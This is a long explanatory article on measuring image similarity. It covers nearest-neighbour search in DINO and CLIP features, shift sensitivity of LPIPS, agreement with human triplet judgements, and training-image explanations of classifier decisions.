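Searches with DINO features usually use cosine similarity. *A Mixed Diet Makes DINO An Omnivorous Vision Encoder* (2026) describes the standard ImageNet test, in which the nearest training images vote on the label and each vote is weighted in proportion to exp(similarity / 0.07). A neighbour with a similarity of 0.8 therefore counts about four times as much as one with 0.7.

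### How much better are the neighbours?

Krizhevsky and colleagues gave an early demonstration with their 2012 network. For each of five test photographs, they showed the six training images with the smallest L2 distance from it in the last hidden layer. They noted that these images were "generally not close in L2" to the test photographs at the pixel level, and that the retrieved dogs and elephants appeared in a variety of poses. Five examples are too few to measure how well the method works, but later work has tested the same idea on whole image collections.

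On CIFAR-10, where random guessing is right 10% of the time, the nearest neighbour by pixel L2 distance has the right label for 35.4% of test images, according to *Image Classification*, a set of notes from a Stanford course. The figure for DINOv2 features is 97.9%. The procedures may differ in details such as the number of neighbours, but that could not account for such a large gap. However, DINOv2 had already learned from a huge number of other images, while pixel distance needs no training. Accuracy also counts only labels, so a neighbour can be correct without looking much like the query.

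ImageNet is harder, with 1,000 classes and about 1.3 million training images. *Rethinking Nearest Neighbors for Visual Classification* (2021) reports 72.7% accuracy for nearest neighbours in the features of a network trained on the class labels, and 76.0% for that network's own classifier. Nearest neighbours reached 81.9% in the features of DINOv2, which trained without labels, and 84.6% in those of DINOv3 after a shortened training run. DINOv3's training data included the ImageNet images but not their labels.

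Finding another picture of the same individual thing is a different task, and the training objective makes a large difference to it. Siméoni and colleagues ranked images by the cosine similarity of their class tokens in three collections: Oxford landmarks, artworks from the Metropolitan Museum, and historical photographs of Amsterdam paired with modern street views. A perfect ranking would score 100. SigLIP 2 and Perception Encoder, like CLIP, learned from captions.

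| Model | ImageNet accuracy, with a trained classifier | Oxford | Museum | Amsterdam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP 2 | 89.1% | 25.1 | 13.9 | 15.5 |
| Perception Encoder | 89.3% | 32.7 | 10.6 | 23.1 |
| DINOv2 | 87.3% | 58.2 | 44.6 | 48.9 |
| DINOv3 | 88.4% | 60.7 | 55.4 | 56.5 |

The four models are almost equally good at naming what a picture shows, but the two trained on captions are much worse at finding the same building or artwork. Model size doesn't explain the gap. Among medium-sized versions, the caption-trained models scored 21.4 and 25.6 on Oxford, while DINOv2 and DINOv3 scored 55.7 and 63.1. The training data may explain part of it, since part of DINOv3's training set consists of web images chosen because they resemble those in selected research collections.

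A newer benchmark, in *Which Dwarf Is This?* (2026), uses nearly identical objects. DINOv3 ranked the right object first for 94.4% of queries, DINOv2 for 93.1% and CLIP for 87.7%, so the gap between the objectives is smaller here. I-JEPA, a larger network trained to predict the features of hidden parts of a picture, scored only 55.6%. This low score may be partly due to the choice of vector, because I-JEPA has no summary vector and the test averaged the vectors of its squares instead.

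### Features still react to small shifts

Convolutional networks are only roughly shift-invariant because they move filters or pooling windows several places at a time. Suppose a filter's responses are (0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0) and a pooling layer keeps the larger of each successive pair. The result is (0, 1, 0, 0). If the picture moves by one pixel, the responses become (0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0) and the result is (0, 1, 1, 0). The total has doubled, so averaging the map afterwards wouldn't restore the original value. In a study that Ghildyal and Liu cite, shifting an image by one pixel changed a classifier's top answer for 30% of 1,000 test images.

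Ghildyal and Liu measured how small shifts affect LPIPS, Zhang and colleagues' perceptual metric. LPIPS compares feature maps from several layers position by position and combines the differences with learned weights. On 64-by-64-pixel images, a one-pixel shift changed which of two candidates LPIPS rated closer to the reference in 6.8% of cases, a little over half the rate for pixel L2. In one example, a one-pixel shift reversed the LPIPS ranking but changed no viewer's choice.

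*An Unsupervised Information-Theoretic Perceptual Quality Metric* seems to contradict this, finding that shifts of a few pixels caused only a negligible drop in the agreement between LPIPS and people. Both findings can hold because a reversal between two nearly tied candidates barely affects average agreement, though it matters to someone who relies on that particular ranking.

Ghildyal and Liu tested a remedy called BlurPool, which blurs a map before discarding some of its values. In the example above, the layer would take the maximum of every neighbouring pair, moving one place at a time, then blur with the weights (¼, ½, ¼), and then keep every second value. The original responses give (0.25, 1, 0.25, 0) and the shifted ones (0, 0.75, 0.75, 0). Both add up to 1.5, and the squared distance between them falls from 1 to 0.375.

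They also reduced the first layer's stride from 4 to 1, so the layer computes about 16 times as many responses. The table shows how often the closer candidate changed for images of 256 by 256 pixels.

| Measure | Shift of 1 pixel | 2 pixels | 3 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel L2 | 3.6% | 7.6% | 10.8% |
| LPIPS, retrained without changes | 2.9% | 3.9% | 3.7% |
| LPIPS with blurring and a smaller stride | 0.6% | 1.1% | 1.5% |
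| PIM | 0.8% | 1.7% | 2.5% |

The changes barely reduced LPIPS's agreement with people. PIM, the metric proposed in *An Unsupervised Information-Theoretic Perceptual Quality Metric*, does about as well but learns from neighbouring video frames, in which the content has often moved slightly. BlurPool cut the rate for a one-pixel shift by 60% to 78% in three other network designs, but by less for three-pixel shifts.

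E-LPIPS, which applies random changes to the images and averages the resulting LPIPS distances, worked less well. Its choice changed in 5.8% of cases after a one-pixel shift and at the same rate after a three-pixel shift, which suggests that the random changes themselves caused many of the reversals.

Vision transformers don't have exact shift invariance either. DINOv3 cuts a picture into squares of 16 pixels, so a one-pixel shift changes the contents of every square. Its tolerance has to come from training on crops taken at many positions. Siméoni and colleagues report that DINOv3 made fewer errors on corrupted ImageNet pictures than the other public models they tested, but the corruptions were changes such as noise and blur, not shifts. Its scores on Oxford and Amsterdam are more relevant, since views of the same building differ by far more than a one-pixel shift. They suggest that a small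 shift will rarely make a search miss the right building, but it could still reorder candidates whose similarities are almost equal.

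## Do feature distances agree with people's judgements of similarity?

Researchers test whether a distance matches people's judgements by asking people to compare images and counting how often the distance gives the same answer. The accuracy figures for DINOv2 and DINOv3 don't show whether a person would have picked the same neighbours.

### Scoring a distance against people who disagree

People find it hard to rate the similarity of two images consistently on a scale, so most studies use triplet judgements, where a person picks either which of two candidates is more similar to a reference or which of three images is the odd one out. Under a given distance, the predicted choice in the first task is the candidate nearer the reference, and in the second it is the image left over after pairing the two closest.

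Several people usually judge each triplet, and a distance's score is the share of them whose answer it matches. If four of five people choose candidate A, a distance that also selects A scores 80%, and one that selects B scores 20%. Random guessing averages 50% when choosing between two candidates and 33.3% when choosing among three images.

Another person judging the same triplets wouldn't score 100% either. Zhang and colleagues estimate the human score for a triplet as p² + (1 − p)², where p is the share of people who chose A. In the example, where 80% chose A, that is 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. A distance that always matches the majority's choice would score 80% on this triplet, so the human score isn't a ceiling, although researchers often treat it as one.

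The formula also overestimates agreement when there are few judges, because it includes comparisons of each person with themselves. If five people split four to one, six of the ten pairs agree, so the real agreement is 60%, but the formula gives 68%. With five judges per triplet, the corrected figure is (score − 0.2) / 0.8.

### The 2018 experiment on distorted patches

Zhang and colleagues collected about 484,000 judgements of 64 by 64 pixel patches cut from photographs. They chose this size partly so that the picture's content would influence people's choices less. For most triplets, they distorted one patch in two ways and asked people which version was closer to the original. Some distortions were simple edits such as blur, noise, shifts, warps and compression. Others came from 96 small neural networks that rebuilt the patch imperfectly. A further test set used the output of real software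 for enlarging pictures, removing blur, adding colour and generating in-between video frames. People took about three seconds per choice.

The researchers then compared pixel measures with distances between network features. Their feature distance, LPIPS, is

d(x, y) = Σₗ (1 / Nₗ) Σₚ ‖wₗ ⊙ (x̂ₗₚ − ŷₗₚ)‖²

Here x̂ₗₚ is the list of all the filters' responses at position p in layer l, scaled to length 1, and Nₗ is the number of positions in that layer. The list wₗ holds one weight per filter, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. If two filters' responses at some position are (3, 4) in one patch and (4, 3) in the other, that position contributes 0.08 when both weights are 1, as in the earlier cosine example, and 0.04 when the second weight is 0.

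Setting every weight to 1 gives the distance for an off-the-shelf network. The researchers also fitted the weights to people's choices while leaving the network unchanged. For a version of AlexNet, the eight-layer network from 2012, about half of the 1,152 fitted weights were zero. The share was 80% in the first layer but only 28% in the last of the five layers used.

| Measure | Simple edits | Networks' distortions | Real software | All |
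|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel L2 | 59.9% | 77.8% | 60.3% | 63.2% |
| SSIM | 60.3% | 79.1% | 59.8% | 63.1% |
| Network with random weights | 60.5% | 80.7% | 61.1% | 64.3% |
| BiGAN, trained without labels | 69.8% | 83.0% | 64.4% | 68.4% |
| AlexNet, trained on ImageNet labels | 70.6% | 83.1% | 65.0% | 68.9% |
| AlexNet with fitted weights | 73.9% | 83.4% | 65.3% | 69.8% |
| People, by the formula above | 80.8% | 84.4% | 69.5% | 73.9% |

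The untrained network did barely better than pixel L2, so most of the gain came from training. Training without labels worked almost as well as training with them. Pixel L2 did far better than chance on distortions made by neural networks. It did worst on simple edits, which include the shifts and warps that pixel distance handles badly.

The overall gap between features and pixels is about six percentage points. This is small compared with the gaps in classification accuracy, but it could not have been much larger because people often disagreed with each other. Each test triplet had five judges, and the human score of 73.9% counts each judge's agreement with themselves. Without that, the score is (73.9 − 20) / 0.8 ≈ 67%. The trained networks agreed with a randomly chosen person about as often as a second person did.

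Retraining a whole network on these judgements was less successful. It raised AlexNet's average over the first two kinds of distortion from 76.8% to 80.6%, but its score on the output of real software fell from 65.0% to 64.3%. The retrained network had probably learned something about the particular distortions as well as about human vision.

### From distortions to pose and layout

LPIPS was trained on pairs of patches that show the same thing with different damage, but someone searching a photo archive usually wants to compare different pictures. DreamSim, which Stephanie Fu and colleagues introduced in 2023, was trained on people's judgements of how similar different pictures are. Those pictures come from a text-to-image generator and differ in higher-level ways such as layout, pose and content.

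Wang and colleagues found that DreamSim agreed with people 96.2% of the time on its own test set, while LPIPS agreed 76.4% of the time. On the 2018 patches the two were about level, at 68.3% and 68.4%. The 96.2% score suggests that people rarely disagreed about DreamSim's test triplets. The triplets are therefore useful for exposing a poor measure, but they can't show how well a measure works when people disagree.

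### Similar in which respect?

People disagree partly because the question doesn't specify which kind of similarity matters. Zhang and colleagues ask whether a red circle is more like a red square or a blue circle. The answer depends on whether a participant gives more weight to colour or shape. To check that their results didn't depend on such decisions, the researchers ran a second test with a correct answer. People saw two patches for one second each, a quarter of a second apart, and said whether they were the same. Measures that predicted choices well in the first test also tended to predict which pairs people confused, with a correlation of 0.93 between the two sets of scores. This suggests that such decisions had little effect on the results for small distorted patches, where colour, shape and content seldom conflict.

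For richer comparisons, the psychologist Amos Tversky argued in 1977 that similarity doesn't behave like a distance at all. Distances are the same in both directions, but people more readily say that North Korea is like China than that China is like North Korea. Distances also obey the triangle inequality, so if A is very close to B and B is very close to C, then A can't be far from C. Yet Jamaica is similar to Cuba in geography, and Cuba was similar to Russia in politics, while Jamaica and Russia have little in common. Tversky proposed a different formula:

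s(a, b) = θ f(A ∩ B) − α f(A − B) − β f(B − A)

A and B are the sets of features of two things, a and b, and f measures how much a set of features matters. Similarity rises with the features they share and falls with those that only one has. If the weights α and β differ, a can be more similar to b than b is to a. The importance of each feature can also change with context. Medin, Goldstone and Gentner reported in 1993 that a snake and a raccoon seemed more alike to people when pets were mentioned.

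An L2 distance between fixed feature vectors is the same in both directions and for every question, so it can't reproduce human judgements that change with either. Wang and colleagues measured how much this reduces agreement with people, using 1,044,495 human votes on 24,342 image triplets that they published in July 2026. People chose the odd one out in a triplet separately for each of several aspects, such as lighting or pose.

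To build the triplets, they had a language model write three variants of a description so that each image would be the odd one out in some respects. One of their examples describes three golden retrievers in a park:

- The first lies down in tall grass, while the other two sit in short grass.
- The second is in dull light and seen from below, while the others are in sunshine at eye level.
- The third has autumn trees and a blurred background, while the others have green trees and sharp backgrounds.

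A measure that assigns one number to each pair always gives the same odd one out, so it can be right on at most two of these six aspects.

A text-to-image generator drew the pictures, and another model revised the list of aspects to match what the pictures showed. Five people then judged each aspect and could answer "can't tell". The researchers dropped any aspect for which three or more people chose that answer. They also asked which image was most different overall.

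The table shows scores on 2,000 triplets that the researchers kept out of training. The first column of figures gives the average over all the aspects, including "overall", and the second gives the score for "overall" alone. TPIPS is the researchers' own measure.

| Measure | All aspects | "Overall" only |
|---|---|---|
| LPIPS | 46.2% | 53.9% |
| DreamSim | 50.5% | 65.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-Embedding, before tuning | 58.3% | 60.1% |
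| TPIPS, a tuned version of that network | 64.1% | 66.5% |

DreamSim was almost as good as TPIPS on the "overall" question but far behind it on the full set. Much of its shortfall therefore comes from the fact that it cannot take the question into account. LPIPS did poorly on both.

Vision-language models, which accept pictures and text together, can take the question into account. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best of those the researchers tested without tuning. When it rated the similarity of two images at a time from 0 to 10, its ratings agreed with people in 58.4% of cases. Agreement rose to 62.0% when it was given all three images at once.

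To tune a network, the researchers turned its similarities into a prediction. If s₁₂ is the similarity of images 1 and 2 for the stated aspect, the predicted probability that image 3 is the odd one out is

P(3) = exp(s₁₂/τ) / [exp(s₁₂/τ) + exp(s₁₃/τ) + exp(s₂₃/τ)]

The constant τ controls how strongly the prediction favours one image. With similarities of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5 and τ = 0.1, the probabilities are 84% for image 3, 11% for image 2 and 4% for image 1. Training adjusts the network until these probabilities match the votes. The best version, which compares the two images inside the network, reached 64.7%, while people scored 67.5%. Tuning cut the gap from 9.1 points to 2.8. The version in the table computes a separate vector for each image. It is slightly less accurate but suits large searches, because the vectors can be stored in advance, with one set for each aspect.

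The human score of 67.5% comes from the same kind of formula as before, with about five votes per question. After the correction, two people would agree about 59% of the time. By that estimate, Gemini already matched a random person's choice about as often as another person would, and the tuned network matched it more often.

To check that the gains weren't specific to one image generator, the researchers also collected votes on the output of 17 other programs. When the programs rendered a scene from exactly the same camera position as the reference photograph, LPIPS agreed with people 96.9% of the time, as often as the tuned network. For 3D objects whose camera positions didn't match the reference, LPIPS agreed with people 65.9% of the time, DreamSim 75.8% and the tuned network 81.2%. LPIPS compares feature maps position by position, which works well when the pictures line up.

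Specifying the respect in which to compare images didn't fully stop other features of the picture from affecting the result. When the researchers prompted TPIPS to compare images by the number of objects, using a picture of two ducks, it rated other pairs of ducks as more similar than pairs of other things.

People also care about different aspects of similarity. In *CLPIPS*, Trinh, Rothenberger and colleagues (2026) asked 20 participants to recreate target pictures with a text-to-image generator and then rank their ten attempts by similarity to the target. Refitting only the weights of LPIPS to these rankings improved its agreement with people on targets it hadn't learned from. But the researchers pooled the participants' rankings, so the improvement may reflect the task more than individual taste.

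### Does better recognition bring better agreement?

Zhang and colleagues found that networks with better features for classifying objects also tended to agree better with people, with a correlation of 0.64. They suggested that good features are useful for many purposes. Kumar, Houlsby and Kalchbrenner (2022), in *Do better ImageNet classifiers assess perceptual similarity better?*, found that agreement with people improved with accuracy only up to a point, and that among modern networks the more accurate classifiers agreed less with people about perceptual similarity. Shallow networks, and networks trained for fewer than five passes over ImageNet, matched the best networks trained directly on human judgements.

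A likely reason is that a classifier improves partly by ignoring differences within a class, such as sharpness or a slight change of colour. People judge distorted patches by those differences.

ImageNet accuracy is also a poor predictor of agreement with people about whole objects. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022) used odd-one-out judgements from THINGS, a collection of photographs of 1,854 kinds of object. Across the networks tested, the correlation between accuracy and agreement with people was only 0.099. The correlation was high when a fixed list of categories, rather than people's choices, determined the correct answer. Better classifiers therefore group objects better by category, but people's choices depend on more than category. The design of the network made no apparent difference to agreement with people, but the training objective had a significant effect.

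In *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026) varied only the training objective. Discriminative training teaches a network to label images, and generative training teaches it which images are likely to occur. The researchers trained 11 versions of one network with different mixtures of the two, from 0 (labelling only) to 1 (generation only). They compared the networks with people on six tests, including the 2018 patches, judgements of how glossy a surface looks, and which parts of a picture people find informative.

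The best mixture lay between 0.3 and 0.8 on every test. On the patches, a mixture of 0.6 agreed most often with people's choices of the closer patch. On the same-or-different test, the best mixture scored 57.5, just below the best ordinary classifier's 58.4. So a mixed objective helps, but only slightly for distances between images. Only the patch test measures similarity between images directly, and the networks were small by current standards. The researchers also say they came up with their explanation of why the best mixture varies between tests after seeing the results.

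### Training on odd-one-out choices

Another approach is to train networks on people's judgements. THINGS contains millions of these, but they cover only a few thousand images. Lampinen and Greff (2025), in *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do*, explain that large networks trained directly on so few images memorise them and lose other skills. They also give an example of networks disagreeing with people. Shown a fox, a starfish and a cat, most people pick the starfish as the odd one out, but most vision networks pick the cat, because they rely more on background colour and texture.

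Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, dealt with the shortage of images in three steps:

1. They took a large image network trained on captions, left it unchanged, and fitted a small transformation of its features to the human judgements. This "teacher" chose the same odd one out as people 61.7% of the time on THINGS, where the human score is 66.7%.
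2. They grouped ImageNet photographs by the teacher's features and drew triplets from the groups, usually with two related images and one less related. The teacher then gave each triplet a set of probabilities, much like those in the formula above.
3. They trained other networks to reproduce these probabilities.

The method appeared in *Nature* in November 2025. The researchers tested it on new human judgements of image triplets at three levels. Coarse triplets mix very different kinds of things, fine triplets contain images from a single category, and boundary triplets contain two images from one category and one from another.

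| Level | Before | After | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse | 36.1–57.4% | 65.7–68.6% | 61.9% |
| Fine | 46.0–62.9% | 58.9–62.9% | 65.9% |
| Boundary | 70.4–93.7% | up to 93.2% | 89.2% |

The ranges cover networks with different training objectives. On coarse triplets, the worst network, an ordinary classifier, scored barely above the 33.3% expected from random guessing. It placed lizards near some plants and fruits with similar textures, colours or backgrounds, but after further training it placed them near other animals. DINOv2 was the best network before this training. On fine triplets, an early DINO network was already the best, and the training did not improve it.

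The trained networks scored higher than people on coarse triplets because the researchers judged each answer by whether it matched the most popular one. A network that learns the popular answer can match it more often than an individual person does.

Tuning also brought the networks' uncertainty closer to people's. The researchers measured a network's uncertainty by how close the three similarities in a triplet were to each other, and people's by how long they took to answer. On coarse triplets, the correlation between the two rose from at most 0.18 to about 0.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose model, agreed with people about as often as the better untuned networks, or slightly more often, but clearly less often than the tuned ones.

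Training the networks to agree with people also improved 32 of the 40 results when the networks had to learn new categories from a single example of each. But this training moves the features of images of the same kind closer together and those of very different kinds further apart. That helps a search for "another animal", but may not help someone looking for one particular animal.

### Charts and satellite pictures

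Nearly all this evidence comes from photographs or imitations of them. In *Seeing Eye to AI?*, Long, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2025) used charts to test features learned from photographs. They took 247 scatterplots that 18 people had sorted into groups by similarity in an earlier study. They computed the distance between every pair of plots, grouped the plots automatically, and compared these groups with the human ones.

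The best networks came closer to the human groups than MS-SSIM on three of four scores, by 14% on average, even though the earlier researchers had tuned MS-SSIM on these same plots. AlexNet and SqueezeNet, a smaller network with similar classification accuracy, were among the best, though much better classifiers were available. Mean squared error did much worse, and networks with random weights did about as badly.

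The same features did poorly on the simple symbols that charts use. People judged yellow to be closer to green than teal was, but LPIPS put yellow and teal about equally far from green. It also matched people's judgements poorly for shapes such as crosses and triangles, though it matched them well for size. This test had only ten colours, ten shapes and ten sizes, but it suggests that good results on a whole chart don't extend to every part of it.

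The result is more surprising for satellite and aerial pictures. In *Rethinking Perceptual Similarity for Remote Sensing*, Underwood, Bosch and colleagues (2026) showed three experienced researchers a reference picture and two computer-made versions of it, and asked which version was closer in layout, boundaries, texture and fine detail. Each row below covers 300 of these triplets, and the score is how often a measure matched the majority's choice. In the last row, the versions were shifted by different amounts, and the less shifted one counted as correct without a vote. RemoteCLIP is CLIP adapted to satellite and aerial pictures. RSPD, the paper's own measure, combines seven of RemoteCLIP's layers.

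| Task | MS-SSIM | LPIPS | DreamSim | RemoteCLIP, final vector | RSPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharpened aerial pictures | 80.0% | 34.7% | 69.7% | 62.3% | 80.3% |
| Sharpened satellite pictures | 95.3% | 35.0% | 90.0% | 41.3% | 95.3% |
| Radar turned into photographs | 95.0% | 62.3% | 51.0% | 24.3% | 96.0% |
| Shifted copies | 62.3% | 91.7% | 97.3% | 81.0% | 94.0% |

MS-SSIM compares pixels, yet it matched people on the first three tasks about as well as the best feature measure. In those tasks the versions lined up exactly with the reference, as the aligned brain scans did. On the shifted copies, MS-SSIM came last. LPIPS scored well below 50% on sharpened pictures, so it usually preferred the version that people rejected. This may be because deep features react strongly to blur, as Zhang and colleagues observed, while a sharpened picture can contain roads or roofs that aren't in the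 reference.

In 2023, Piper Wolters and colleagues had found almost the opposite for sharpened satellite pictures. In their study, SSIM agreed with people about as often as chance would, and the cosine similarity of CLIP vectors agreed about 85% of the time. The two studies used different pictures, people and versions of CLIP, but they also set different tasks. Underwood and colleagues say that people in the earlier study saw two outputs side by side, while their own participants also saw the reference. People may choose the more realistic picture when they have no reference for judging accuracy.

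## Which similar images explain a classifier's decision?

A distance that matches people's judgments of similarity can still explain a classifier's decision poorly, because the network may have relied on something no viewer would notice. Explanation by example means showing training images that resemble the classified picture. Hanawa and colleagues judge such explanations by whether they are faithful, meaning they reflect the process that led the model to its output, and plausible, meaning they convince the people who read them.

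These standards can conflict. If a network labels pictures as horses because of a photographer's watermark in the corner, the faithful examples are other watermarked pictures, which will confuse a viewer who doesn't notice the watermark. Ordinary pictures of horses would look convincing but wouldn't explain the network's decision.

Pixel distance doesn't depend on the model. A given picture has the same nearest neighbours whether the network is excellent, poor or randomly weighted, so those neighbours can't explain why one network labels the picture correctly and another doesn't. Poché and colleagues say that neighbours found this way give information about the data rather than the model. The exception is a classifier that itself uses pixel distance, whose decisions these neighbours can help explain.

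### One fish and two classifiers

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, compared such a classifier with a neural network. They trained both to tell dogs from fish, using 900 ImageNet photographs of each.

The first classifier was an SVM that measures the similarity of two images as exp(−γ‖x − y‖²), where γ is a constant and ‖x − y‖ is the pixel distance. Its score for a new image is a weighted sum of the similarities to the training images. Distant images add little to the score, because if an image at some distance has a similarity of 0.37, one twice as far away has 0.018. The second classifier was Inception v3, with only its final layer retrained on the dog and fish images.

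They then took a photograph of a fish that both classifiers got right, and used the influence function to estimate how much each training image had helped or hurt each classifier's prediction. For the SVM, influence fell as pixel distance grew, to almost nothing for images far from the test photograph. Nearby fish mostly helped and nearby dogs mostly hurt. For Inception, influence was much less closely tied to pixel distance. Its two most helpful images shared the distinctive characteristics of clownfish, while the SVM's two matched the test photograph only superficially. Some dog images were also among those that most helped Inception recognise the fish.

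This is a single test photograph, so it illustrates the difference without measuring how common it is. But the formula shows why a dog can help. Retraining only the final layer amounts to logistic regression, a weighted sum of features turned into a probability. If we removed the training image x, the loss on the test image (a number that measures how wrong the prediction is) would rise by about

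(1/n) · y_test · y · p_test · p · x_testᵀ H⁻¹ x

Here n is the number of training images, y is +1 for a fish and −1 for a dog, and p is the probability the model gives to the wrong label for that image. The matrix H describes how the features vary together across the training set. A positive result means x helped. Training images that are hard for the model have a large p, so they have more influence.

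If all vectors have the same length, L2 distance ranks images by the plain inner product of x_test and x, which leaves out both p and H. Pixel values are never negative, so neither is this inner product. In Koh and Liang's classifier that separates handwritten 1s from 7s, every training 7 would therefore seem to help with a test 7 if H were left out, but they show that many of them hurt. For example, suppose a test image with two pixels is (1, 0) and a training image with the same label is (0.5, 1), so their inner product is 0.5. If the two pixels usually brighten together, H might have 1s on its diagonal and 0.8 elsewhere, and x_testᵀ H⁻¹ x is then (0.5 − 0.8) / 0.36 ≈ −0.83. The result is negative because, relative to the usual pattern, the second pixel is too dark in the test image and too bright in the training image.

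The sign of y reverses the result for a training image with the other label, so a dog image helps the classifier recognise a fish if its features are opposite to the fish's in this adjusted sense. A search for similar images will rarely return such a dog image, whichever distance it uses.

Koh and Liang also produced training images that looked the same but affected the network differently. They altered single training photographs so slightly that the stored pixel values, rounded to whole numbers, did not change. For each of the 591 test photographs that the network had labelled correctly, they tried to flip its answer by altering one of the 1,800 training images and retraining the final layer. They succeeded on 335. In pixel distance, the alterations moved the images by less than 1% of the average distance between a training image and the centre of its class. In Inception features, they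 moved the images by about as much as the average distance measured in those features.

### Three tests for similar images

Hanawa and colleagues turned the two standards into tests that any measure should pass before someone uses it for explanations.

- **Model randomisation.** Rank the training images by similarity to a test image, once with the trained network and once with a network of random weights. The correlation between the rankings should be close to 0. For pixel distance it is exactly 1.
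- **Same class.** The most similar training image should have the label that the network predicted. An explanation of the form "this is a cat because it resembles this dog" looks broken, and people may then ignore a model that is working well.
- **Same subclass.** Merge the original classes at random into two groups, A and B, and train a network to tell only the groups apart. The most similar image to a cat should still be a cat, even though the network only ever saw the label A.

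The tests used two sets of images, two of text and two of measurements, with small neural networks and logistic regression. Each test used 500 items and ten repetitions. The table gives average success rates for some of the 14 measures. For the text and measurement data, "raw input" means the words or measurements themselves.

| Measure | Same class | Same subclass | Depends on the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
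| L2, raw input | 61.5% | 64.4% | No |
| L2, last hidden layer | 88.0% | 63.1% | Yes |
| Cosine, all hidden layers | 87.1% | 73.8% | Not on every data set |
| Influence function | 37.2% | 30.9% | Yes |
| Influence function, as a cosine | 77.9% | 65.9% | Yes |
| Cosine of loss gradients | 99.6% | 75.3% | Yes |

On the subclass test, the last hidden layer did no better than the raw input. The raw-input row also includes logistic regression, which has no hidden layers, but leaving it out doesn't change the result. Over the seven neural networks alone, the raw input averages about 61% and the last hidden layer about 63%.

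The results also differ greatly between the image sets, which the averages don't show. Pixel distance does well on MNIST because the digits are aligned, but CIFAR-10 photographs are not aligned. The next table gives the results for images only. MobileNetV2 has 2.2 million weights, and the small networks have about 12,000.

| Measure | MNIST, small network: class / subclass | CIFAR-10, small network: class / subclass | CIFAR-10, MobileNetV2: class / subclass |
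|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel L2 | 93% / 93% | 26% / 29% | 26% / 26% |
| L2, last hidden layer | 99% / 89% | 75% / 35% | 100% / 29% |
| Cosine, all hidden layers | 98% / 98% | 71% / 50% | 97% / 71% |
| Cosine of loss gradients | 99% / 97% | 99% / 43% | 99% / 54% |

When MobileNetV2 was trained to distinguish all ten classes of photograph, the most similar image by its last layer was almost always in the predicted class. When it was trained to distinguish only the two merged groups, the most similar image had the right original class 29% of the time. Picking at random within the right group would score 20% if each group holds five of the ten classes. With both photograph networks, cosine similarity over all the hidden layers did better on this subclass test than the gradient measure, which the researchers recommend based on all their tests.

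When the measure used all the layers, its rankings on MNIST depended too little on training. The rankings from a trained network and a random one had a correlation of 0.78, probably because a small network with random filters still passes on much of a digit's shape. On CIFAR-10 the correlation was below 0.1, so this weakness doesn't apply there.

People usually see several examples at once, and a stricter version of the tests requires all ten most similar images to pass. With the small CIFAR-10 network, the gradient measure passed the same-class version for 92% of test images, the last layer for 30% and pixel distance for none. No measure passed the subclass version for more than 2% of test images.

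### Why the last layer loses detail

Training doesn't require a network to keep cats and lorries apart in its last hidden layer if both belong to group A, just as it doesn't require it to separate poodles from Labradors if both are labelled "dog". Earlier layers still represent the shapes and textures that later layers combine, which would explain why including them raised MobileNetV2's subclass score from about 30% to 71%. Hanawa and colleagues don't give a reason, but their results fit this one.

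The subclass test assumes that the network distinguishes the subclasses. If a network has merged cats and lorries by the time it reaches its answer, then showing a lorry to explain a cat may be faithful, however odd it looks. A two-dimensional plot of the activity of all the layers, made to check this assumption, showed clear clusters for MNIST but only vague ones for CIFAR-10. Some of the low scores on photographs may therefore reflect what the networks learned, and the test can't separate that from a fault in the measure.

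### Why inner products choose extreme images

The influence function and several related measures did badly for a simpler reason. Each is an inner product between two vectors, which grows with the vectors' lengths. For the query (1, 1), an identical candidate has an inner product of 2. The candidate (10, −5) points in a very different direction, with a cosine of only 0.32, but it ranks higher because its inner product is 5.

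In the CIFAR-10 experiment, only a few training images had very long vectors. These images were extreme hubs, which these measures selected repeatedly for test images of every class. Neither L2 distance nor cosine similarity favours long vectors.

Turning the influence function into a cosine, which ignores vector length, raised its same-class score on MNIST from 9% to 82%. On CIFAR-10 with the small network, the score rose only from 10% to 12%, so vector length doesn't fully explain the low scores.

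### Comparing gradients

The gradient of the loss gives, for every weight in the network, how a small change in that weight would affect the error on one image. Two images whose gradients point the same way would change the weights in the same direction during training. The gradient measure is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, with the network's prediction used as the test image's label.

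For logistic regression, Hanawa and colleagues show that it splits into two factors:

cosine of gradients = cos(r, r′) · cos(x, x′)

The first factor compares the residuals, and the second compares the inputs. An image's residual r is the list of predicted probabilities minus a list with 1 for the image's label and 0 for every other class. Suppose the classes are cat, dog and lorry.

- The test image has probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the prediction is "cat", so r = (−0.3, 0.2, 0.1).
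- A training cat with probabilities of 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05 has r′ = (−0.2, 0.15, 0.05). The cosine of the residuals is 0.996.
- A training dog with probabilities of 0.15, 0.8 and 0.05 has r′ = (0.15, −0.2, 0.05), and the cosine is −0.84.

The dog's score would be −0.84 even if its input were identical to the test image's. The residual cosine is never negative for two images with the same label, but it can be for images with different labels. So the near-perfect score on the same-class test comes largely from the formula's use of the training image's label, which L2 distance between features doesn't use. A rule that searched by pixel distance among only the images with the predicted label would score 100%.

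The subclass test is more informative about gradients because the labels don't help there. Residuals alone scored at about chance, so the detail must have come from the rest of the gradient.

Gradients also take far more computation and storage than features. Each gradient has as many numbers as the network has weights, so MobileNetV2 with 50,000 training images would require storing 110 billion numbers. Yolcu, Wiegand and colleagues (*DualView*, 2024) repeated the two class tests with a related gradient measure. The full version took too long for CIFAR-10, so they used random projections to compress the gradients instead.

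They also tested explanations on errors with a known cause. They altered some training images of one class in a fixed way, which taught the network to associate the alteration with that class. Then they made the same alteration to test images of other classes and kept the ones the network now misclassified. Since the alteration caused these errors, a faithful explanation should show an altered training image, which a random choice would do 3% of the time. This is a harder test of faithfulness than swapping in random weights, which shows only that the ranking depends on the model in some way.

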